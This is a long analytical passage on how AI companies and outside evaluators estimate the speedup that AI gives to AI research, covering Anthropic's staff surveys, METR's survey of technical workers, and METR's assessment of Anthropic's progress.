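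Two of the eight participants expected AI agents to write and run experiments from a plain-language description within that time, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. Less than two years later, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 4x. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and one participant's forecast is weak evidence about the field, but the contrast shows that an old prediction is a poor substitute for a current estimate.

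Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) had a larger and more varied sample in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven participants through relevant papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from other participants. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were in academia. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

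The interviewers did not ask for an estimate of the current speedup in any of their 14 main questions. They asked how participants expected AI to accelerate AI research in the coming years and what might limit that acceleration, and they also asked about risks and policies. Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then works more and more independently. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

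Some participants mentioned speedups. One company researcher expected future tools like Claude Code to add "5x" to coding speed, and gave a figure of three to five times for a later stage in which AI handles parts of the research on its own. Since the figure for the more advanced AI was no higher, both are better read as loose descriptions than as estimates. They also describe an individual's future speed rather than a company's current progress.

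The study is more informative about how the choice of respondents can affect an estimate. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), lists three explanations from participants: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, company researchers see progress at first hand, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Seeing progress at first hand is a reason to trust company researchers more than outsiders on the current speedup, but the other two explanations are reasons to trust them less.

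These differences come from a small, non-random group, and most people invited did not take part. The interviewers asked participants about *AI 2027* and summarized it for those who didn't know it, which may have influenced some later answers. One person developed the interview categories, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, so the counts depend partly on those judgments.

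In both studies, some participants recommended collecting the evidence the interviews lacked. Five of Owen's eight participants suggested measuring how much more productive AI tools make researchers. A nonprofit researcher told Field and colleagues that measuring uplift directly at the frontier companies would be most useful.

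## Staff surveys and leaders' estimates from AI companies

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times about how much AI raises their productivity, mostly to inform a safety decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, requires it to judge whether a new model could do an entry-level researcher's job or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic used to rule this out with automated research tasks, until its models passed almost all of them. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained in the system card (its report on the model's tests and risks) that the decision now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

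The table converts the published gains into multipliers, so a gain of 100 percent appears as 2x.

| Survey | Published | Respondents | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Not specified | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Study of work at Anthropic | December 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Working without Claude, by implication | 1.5x, up from 1.2x a year earlier |
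| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16, not only heavy users | Not specified | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Technical staff, number not specified | No AI | Geometric mean about 4x |

### How the type of average changes the result

Suppose five employees estimate their speedups at 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 4x and 8x. The three types of average used in Anthropic's surveys would each give a different result, and they would change by different amounts if the highest estimate were 20x instead of 8x.

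| Average | How to calculate it | Original answers | With 20x as the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 2x | 2x |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the five answers and take the fifth root | 2.6x | 3.1x |
| Mean | Add the five answers and divide by five | 3.3x | 5.7x |

How the five people work together determines which of these is closest to the group's speedup. If they have separate projects of equal value, their total output rises by the mean, 3.3x. If they take turns on one project, each doing a stage that used to take equally long, the project finishes only 2.1 times as fast, because the stages that sped up least now take up most of the time. If many projects pass through all five people, the 1.2x stage limits the group's output until the company moves staff to it. A company's research mixes all three patterns, so even accurate individual answers would not give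 the company's speedup.

### The two surveys of 2025

The larger survey appeared in the study *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. According to an online guide that summarizes it, *How Claude Sonnet 4.6 Agent Teams Achieve 4x Productivity* (2026), respondents used Claude for 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. Their reported productivity gain rose from 20 to 50 percent over the same year, and 14 percent of them reported gains above 100 percent.

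Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire for this study, asked people how Claude currently affected their productivity, with options such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". An average of these answers depends on the value analysts assign to each option, especially any option without an upper limit. "More done" is also ambiguous, since a member of the team that filters training text, from the earlier example, could honestly answer based on how long the week's work would have taken without AI (3.75x) or on how much it was worth (1.5x). Because the question was about Claude, a respondent might also imagine working without Claude but with another company's model.

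For the Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic asked 18 technical employees to test the model on their own research tasks for more than two hours and take notes before estimating their gain. This was more careful than most surveys, but most of the participants were among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code. That selection alone could explain much of the difference from the larger survey, in which about 18 of the 132 respondents (14 percent) reported gains above 2x. A survey of only those respondents would have had the same number of participants and a median above 2x.

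The mean of the Opus 4.5 survey also depended heavily on half of the participants. Nine reported gains below 100 percent, so the other nine must have averaged more than 340 percent, or 4.4x, for the mean to reach 220 percent. To rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability level, Anthropic required that fewer than half of the participants think it could fully automate a junior researcher's work and that the median productivity boost be below 3x. The median of 2x met the second condition, but the mean of 3.2x would not have.

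Most participants said they would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, the software that lets a model edit files and run programs. Their estimates therefore reflect both the model and its software, and Anthropic concluded that the software contributed more. Improving Claude Code could raise the next survey's result even if the model stayed the same.

### Sixteen people and Claude Opus 4.6

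For the next survey, on Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance work. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, though people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. The median stayed at 2x. Opus 4.6 was better than the previous model, but its survey included fewer heavy users, so comparing the two medians can't show whether the gain from AI had grown.

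The mean fell from 3.2x to 2.5x and again depended heavily on the highest answers. If only one of the 16 people reported the maximum gain of 700 percent, leaving out that answer lowers the mean gain from 152 percent to about 115 percent, or from 2.5x to about 2.15x.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this view, such as a very low estimate of their own productivity gain. Anthropic contacted all five and learned that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level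 researcher under those conditions.

These conversations are good evidence that even people who build AI models misread questions about them. But Anthropic doesn't describe similar conversations with the eleven who had said it was unlikely, and checking only the positive answers can lower the count but not raise it. It also doesn't describe rechecking the productivity estimates, though questions about productivity are at least as easy to misread.

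### The 4x for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the 4x figure on April 7, 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It asked technical staff about their productivity uplift from the model "relative to zero AI assistance", a baseline it had not specified when describing its two previous surveys. The answers varied widely. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that the result fit its own experience of the model, but it did not give the number of respondents or the exact question.

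The same card reports a survey of 18 people on the model's strengths and weaknesses. One of them thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on supporting software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but held none this time.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), compared the Mythos figure with the results for Opus 4.6 and described the increase as growth of about 16x per year. A rise from a mean of 2.5x to a geometric mean of 4x in two months gives roughly that rate. Comparing these two kinds of average understates the increase, because a geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same answers. But the respondents and the baseline may also have differed. Employees who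 compared Opus 4.6 with older AI tools, and Mythos with no AI at all, would have reported a jump even if both models helped them equally.

Todd doubted the size of the gains as well as their growth. He noted that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take people 14 hours, but reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks that take about one hour. From this he guessed that the model could automate less than half of a researcher's work. Even if AI did half of a job instantly, the job would go only twice as fast, unless the researcher switched to projects with much more routine engineering. Todd also thought the survey overrepresented the heaviest users. This is true of the Opus 4.5 survey, but Anthropic tried to correct the problem in the Opus 4.6 survey.

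Anthropic published more about the Mythos survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it released soon afterwards. As the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect Mythos to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were almost evenly split on whether it would manage week-long tasks with unclear goals by then, but thought it probably would manage week-long tasks with a clear scope. Far more people expected such abilities within three months than thought Mythos already had them.

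These answers concern what Mythos can do alone, so they don't give a speedup figure, but they make it harder to interpret the 4x as a speedup of all of an employee's work. Someone who still has to plan the week, clear up ambiguities and check the results can be many times faster at coding without being four times faster overall. In the system card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and that its capabilities were on the expected trend.

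### Amodei's 15 to 20 percent

On the Dwarkesh podcast of February 13, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei estimated that coding models gave a "total factor" speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent. He said the speedup had been about 5 percent six months earlier, too little to matter. Also in February 2026, Anthropic staff reported a median gain of 100 percent from Opus 4.6.

In economics, total factor productivity measures how much a producer gets out of all its inputs combined. If Amodei meant the term in this sense, Anthropic would get 1.15 to 1.2 times as much research from the same people and chips, which is close to what a progress multiplier measures. He may instead have used the phrase loosely to mean AI progress as a whole.

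His estimate can be right even if nobody on his staff exaggerated. The filtering team's 3.75x is close to the 4x that Anthropic's staff later reported for Mythos, but the team's serial labor acceleration was only 1.5x. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.5x acceleration makes research 1.25 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.17 times as fast. A company of such teams could publish a staff survey near 4x while its chief executive correctly estimated a 17 percent speedup in AI progress.

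Alternatively, the staff figures may accurately measure how much AI speeds up labor, but extra labor may add little to AI progress. Anthropic's argument about Mythos gives some support to this explanation.

### How much uplift would double AI progress

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Mythos Preview card reports that, up to the release of Mythos, the score rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as on the earlier trend, depending on where one divides the period. Faster progress counts toward Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration only if AI automation causes it, so the company had to show that AI had not caused the increase.

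Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because the advances are secret, though Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. The company also looked into several early reports that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic concedes that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. Even so, these early misjudgments are a reason for caution about the 4x estimate, since employees were judging their own gains from the same new model.

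Anthropic combined the 4x uplift from the staff survey with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and got an overall progress multiplier below 2x. From this, it claims that reaching 2x would take an uplift of around 40x, about ten times the observed figure. Greenblatt's calculation for Redwood Research put the required uplift at 5.3x.

Anthropic did not give the labor exponent behind its estimate, but we can infer it from Greenblatt's formula. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, research has to go 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. For 40 times as much labor to speed up research by only that much, the exponent must be about 0.25, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55. If algorithms account for only half of progress, research has to go three times as fast, and the exponent is about 0.3. Both values are low but not absurd. An exponent of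 0.3 is at the bottom of the range that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, and it is close to researchers' share of the cost of training AI models. Anthropic's claim therefore doesn't require a hard ceiling on research speed.

An exponent of 0.25 also roughly reproduces Amodei's estimate. If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, the Opus 4.6 survey's median of 2x gives overall progress of 1.13x, and its mean of 2.5x gives 1.17x. Anthropic's leaders may therefore believe their staff's figures and give labor little weight. Greenblatt doesn't believe the figures, though he gives labor more weight than that. He guessed 1.55x, with low confidence, and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

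The two positions imply nearly the same overall speedup in April 2026, about 1.27x on Anthropic's assumptions and 1.18x on Greenblatt's. But if the labor speedup grew fivefold from there, overall progress would go about 1.7 times as fast on Anthropic's assumptions and 2.4 times as fast on Greenblatt's. Telling which position is right would take separate evidence on how much labor has sped up, or on how much that labor contributes, rather than just an estimate of today's overall speedup.

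Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's point that the AECI is backward-looking. Anthropic had argued that even if AI had caused the faster progress, the models used to build Mythos would be responsible, not Mythos itself. Greenblatt replied that if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, people should expect a larger one from a stronger model. Anthropic is right about which models would be responsible, but that gives no reason to expect less acceleration from Mythos.

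If Greenblatt became convinced that the 4x was real serial labor acceleration, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Most of the change in his forecast would come from learning that AI was already much further along than he had thought, and less from expecting faster progress afterwards. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent on it, or to say plainly if it didn't consider the survey very meaningful.

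### METR's review of the survey

In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample of 16 people, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

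METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. This criticism matters more for the progress multiplier, because a survey that mainly asks whether a model can replace a researcher can miss such a speedup. All 16 respondents could correctly answer no even if AI made each of them twice as fast.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

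Anthropic appears to have revised the report in response. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one that accounts for planned changes, and it expected Anthropic to make similar changes in the public report. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

Greenblatt would instead rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each measure of uplift means and have thought about AI forecasting than from an unbiased sample. A larger sample reduces the influence of a single 700 percent answer, but it doesn't help if most people misread the question in the same way. A small group of forecasting enthusiasts might read it correctly and still share a bias toward expecting fast progress. Anthropic could survey a large sample and then ask randomly chosen respondents, including some with low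 estimates, how they arrived at their numbers.

### What AI companies could disclose

For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI Futures Project's small survey offers only the private estimates of a few current and former employees, not company figures. Besides surveying its staff, a company could report how often its AI agents complete the research tasks people give them.

An agent's completion rate alone doesn't determine how much it speeds up a researcher, because the speedup also depends on how much of the job consists of such tasks and how much work remains for the person. Suppose a task would take three hours by hand, and handing it to the agent and checking the result takes half an hour. When the agent fails, the researcher has spent that half hour and still has to do the whole task alone. If such tasks make up 30 percent of the job, the researcher works 1.03 times as fast when the agent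 completes a quarter of them and 1.11 times as fast when it completes half. If they make up 60 percent, the figures are 1.05x and 1.25x. These are labor speedups, and the effect on research would be smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies for data that would make such conversions less speculative. They most wanted to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and how the companies split research spending among people, data, experiment compute and running AI models for research. They also asked for direct measures of what models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. The spending data would help narrow down the labor exponent, on which Anthropic and Greenblatt differ by a factor of two.

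## METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, more than twice as many as took part in any of Anthropic's surveys. METR asked the same people several versions of the question, so its results can show how much the wording matters. Comparing Anthropic's surveys can't show this, because both the questions and the respondents differed from survey to survey.

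The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70 percent of them an average of $200 each. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months, and used AI agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

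Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than others, or hold unusual views. The results are therefore a poor guide to technical workers in general, but they show much more reliably how wording affected people's answers, because the same people answered every version.

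### Four questions about the same work

METR asked three questions about value and one about speed. It defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". A May 2026 Financial Times newsletter, *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, printed the value questions in full.

| Question | What respondents estimated |
|---|---|
| Copies (value) | How many people with their skills and knowledge, but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them |
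| Months (value) | How many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's |
| Fraction (value) | What fraction of the value they now deliver they could still produce if AI tools became unavailable |
| Speed | How long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it |

The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median answer to the speed question was 3x. The choice of question alone could therefore have more than doubled the headline result.

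Some of the differences among the value questions are hard to explain. Answers to the months and fraction questions differed noticeably, even though someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they could produce half as much value without it. The Financial Times reports that the fraction question produced the smallest gain, 1.6x on average. One possible reason is that a large gain sounds more extreme when expressed as a loss. To report a 10x gain, a respondent has to say that 90 percent of their value would disappear without AI.

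METR also expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, just as parallel labor acceleration is higher than serial labor acceleration. The answers didn't clearly show this, so respondents may not have noticed the difference between the questions.

METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The median multiplier therefore rose by about 54 percent in the first year and was expected to rise by another 25 percent in the second. Respondents gave the 2025 estimate from memory, and those who feel AI has recently transformed their work may remember earlier tools as less useful than they were.

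### Why the speed gain is larger

In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) attributed the gap between speed and value to task substitution, meaning that people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. For example, an engineer might spend half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

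Before AI, the engineer finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request per day. With AI, the same division of time produces four documents and four pull requests. METR compares the two days in three ways:

- **Old tasks.** With AI, the old day's output would take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.67x.
- **New tasks.** Without AI, the new day's output would take 24 hours instead of eight, a gain of 3x.
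- **Value.** This depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. METR assumes that the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that extra pull requests add less and less unless the number of documents rises too. Value then increases from about 1.8 to 4, a gain of 2.24x.

If a pull request took one hour without AI and half an hour with it, the three gains would be much closer together, at 1.33x, 1.5x and 1.41x. The choice of measure matters more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others.

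Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the gain in value lies between the other two, assuming that people divide their time in the most valuable way and that doubling everything they produce doubles its value. The engineer could use the time saved to do more of the old tasks, so switching to a different mix must be worth at least as much. But the new mix includes work the engineer had not considered worth doing when it took longer, so counting all the hours it would once have taken exaggerates its value. METR notes that the order could reverse if people misjudge where AI helps them, or spend time on it now in order to learn.

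The speed question can refer to either set of tasks. In the example, a respondent who thought of the old tasks would answer 1.67x and one who thought of the new tasks would answer 3x. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees have been thinking of the new tasks when they answer their company's surveys, which would make the results too high.

The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so AI saved him a great deal of time. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Kwa gives similar examples from METR, such as a tool that maps how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

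Kwa also points out that such work must have some value if people use their time sensibly. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to build by hand but takes one hour with AI. Someone who chooses to build it must value it at least as much as an hour of their ordinary coding, so it is worth at least a twenty-fifth of what 25 hours of that coding would be worth. This lower limit doesn't hold if they build it mainly for fun.

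METR was surprised that its respondents' speed and value answers did not differ more. It had expected many cases like an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helped with nothing else, that week's speed gain would be 3.9x (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), although the website might add little to the academic's research. The survey's medians of 3x for speed and up to 2x for value look more like an engineer's day in which the extra work is useful but worth less than the time it would have taken without AI. The gap may also be small because some respondents were thinking about speed when they answered the value questions.

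One of the newsletter's writers, a data columnist, shows how easily that can happen. Asked how long it would take to match last month's work without AI, the columnist said perhaps an extra week, or about 1.25x. But two of those five days would have gone to extras that readers might not have missed. The question was about equally valuable work, so a better answer would have been three extra days, or 1.15x in a month of 20 working days.

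### Checks on the answers

METR gave each response points for careless or contradictory answers, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, and removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. About two-thirds of all respondents had at least one problem, most often working hours that added up to an impossible total. A stricter or looser cutoff barely changes most of the main results, but it has a larger effect on the median speed gain and the forecast for 2027.

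Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, but this is only weak evidence that they were accurate. Respondents may have noticed that METR was checking for consistency, and consistent answers can still be wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep them for a month. That seems broadly compatible with a large gain, but METR considers the result weak evidence. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, and some respondents named amounts above their estimated pay. The amount an employee would give up is also a poor measure of the gain because most of the extra value goes to the employer.

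METR found more reason for doubt when it looked closely at the highest answers, from seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. For two of them, METR could see public results of the work and was confident that both had overstated their gain. Two others gave descriptions that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

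People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at startups reported higher value gains, while people who spent less of their time coding reported lower ones. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group it examined. They may do different work from the other respondents, or have less opportunity to switch to tasks where AI helps most. They also know about the trial in which developers overestimated their gains, and may have lowered their answers because of it. METR leans weakly toward the view that this made its employees more accurate, but they could also have overcorrected. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent measure of what anyone produced.

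### From one person's value to a lab's progress

Even a perfectly accurate answer to a value question would not be a progress multiplier, most obviously because METR did not ask respondents about algorithmic progress. A founder may value a finished product and a PhD student a finished thesis, but neither necessarily improves AI models.

At an AI company, the compute available for experiments would also limit the effect. If everyone there became 1.4x as productive in METR's sense, research would go about 1.2x as fast by Greenblatt's formula, and a 2x gain would make it about 1.46x as fast. Someone who mistook the 3x speed gain for a gain in value would calculate 1.83x. The wording of the question alone can therefore change the estimated multiplier from 1.2x to 1.8x. That difference is nearly as large as the one Greenblatt's whole range of labor exponents would make at a labor speedup of 4x.

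Individual gains also don't simply add up within an organization. The Financial Times newsletter cites a report by Faros, a software development platform, based on activity data from 22,000 developers. With AI, they started more projects and wrote more code, but review and testing took longer, and incidents tripled compared with periods of low AI use. A developer who submits twice as many changes may sincerely report a 2x gain while colleagues fall behind on reviewing them. The data didn't come from AI research labs, but labs also have to review code and check results.

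Other omissions would make the survey's figures too low. METR notes that adding up individual gains leaves out improvements in how a company organizes its work, as well as research that AI does on its own and no employee would count as theirs. Also, in the months question only one person loses access to AI, and that person could still use the tools and results that colleagues produced with it. In the comparison behind the progress multiplier, the whole company loses access.

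### Better ways to ask

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the gain across their company's employees, measured in value instead of speed. These people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI pays off, and METR expects them to be less biased than employees judging themselves. METR's own survey doesn't test this, because the founders and managers in it answered about their own work. Managers may see more of what a team delivers, but they may also have a stake in showing that the AI budget was well spent.

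METR would also shorten its survey, since many participants complained of fatigue. It would give people a reason to answer honestly about what their AI tools are worth by taking the tools away for a month with some probability. It would ask what employers would pay to keep the tools, too.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives more specific advice. The survey of Anthropic's staff about Opus 4.6 began by telling them that the results would help decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold. A heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought such phrases could push employees toward answers that made the model look less capable, and recommended neutral wording. When the survey asked how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level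 researcher, the lowest option was "below 50 percent", so people who thought it almost impossible had to choose the same answer as people who thought it nearly as likely as not. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

Greenblatt would rather survey well-informed employees than a representative sample. METR's own staff are probably the closest to such a group among its respondents, and their low answers suggest that familiarity with the subject changes the result. In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also proposed that an outside organization survey or interview staff and leaders at all the AI companies in the same way. Researchers could add data on what employees do with AI, and correct for low-value tasks that employees would have skipped without it.

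*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, including regular staff surveys. The surveys would cover each type of task separately, such as coding, experiment design, data analysis and the review of AI-generated work. Companies could then compare teams and see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as research that makes models more capable.

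Chan and colleagues' sample questions ask about percentage speedups and hours saved, so on their own they would have the problem METR found with speed. But Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers divide their time, and these records could work well with the survey answers. In the example of the engineer, AI speeds up pull requests fivefold and documents not at all. Combining those speedups with the division of time before AI gives one limit on the gain in value, 1.67x, and combining them with the division of time now gives the other, 3x. However, companies may lack good records from before AI, and the categories can hide substitution. In METR's example, AI may translate a particular paragraph five times faster without making all of a translator's former work five times faster.

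Across repeated surveys, reported gains could level off even while the true gain keeps rising. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overestimate AI tools at first, then underestimate them as the novelty fades and expectations rise. Researchers may also stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over completely.

METR hopes to survey the same participants again, which would show whether the gains they report in March 2027 match the 2.5x they expected. It also wants to survey staff at the major AI companies. It has since studied one of them closely for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

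## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied from the inside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to the company's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR's researchers examined company records, interviewed about fifteen employees and then made their own judgment, in which employees' estimates played only a small part.

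They published three main conclusions on November 5, each harder for outsiders to check than the one before:

- Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier.
- All the evidence together suggests that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.
- AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

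### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the main stages of training, along with staff surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records and employees for information about them.

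In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

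Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they were commercially necessary.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. He also read METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Informed readers might therefore still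 disagree after seeing an unredacted report.

### The rise in benchmark scores

The benchmark result is the part outsiders can examine best. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's capability score, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to construct the index. The index has to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, and difficulty has no natural unit. Suppose one model raises the success rate on an easy benchmark from 60 to 80 percent, and its successor raises the rate on a hard one from 10 to 30 percent. Whether the second improvement is larger depends on how far apart the index places the two benchmarks. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates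 ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The result also depends on whose models METR counts, and the estimate fell to 1.4x when it included all developers' models. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. If that was a temporary dip, some of the later increase is only a return to normal.

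The scores of newer, unreleased models, by contrast, raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7x that Anthropic had given in a system card for one of its Haiku models. These scores keep rising along the steeper line, which makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap and that the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

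However, AI capability can jump once and also improve faster in each month afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line. This version fit the data quite well, and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. The ratio was 1.69 if the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for researchers to learn the new tool and train the next model with it. dprkay guessed that progress had recently reached about twice the old pace but had been closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

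| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7x |
| A jump at Mythos and then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63x to 1.69x |

All of these estimates are above 1x, so the data are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster than they used to, but much weaker evidence that the rate has doubled.

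### From benchmarks to an overall judgment

METR's overall estimate of about 2x compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider at both ends than the confidence interval for the benchmark scores, which is appropriate because that interval leaves out most possible sources of error.

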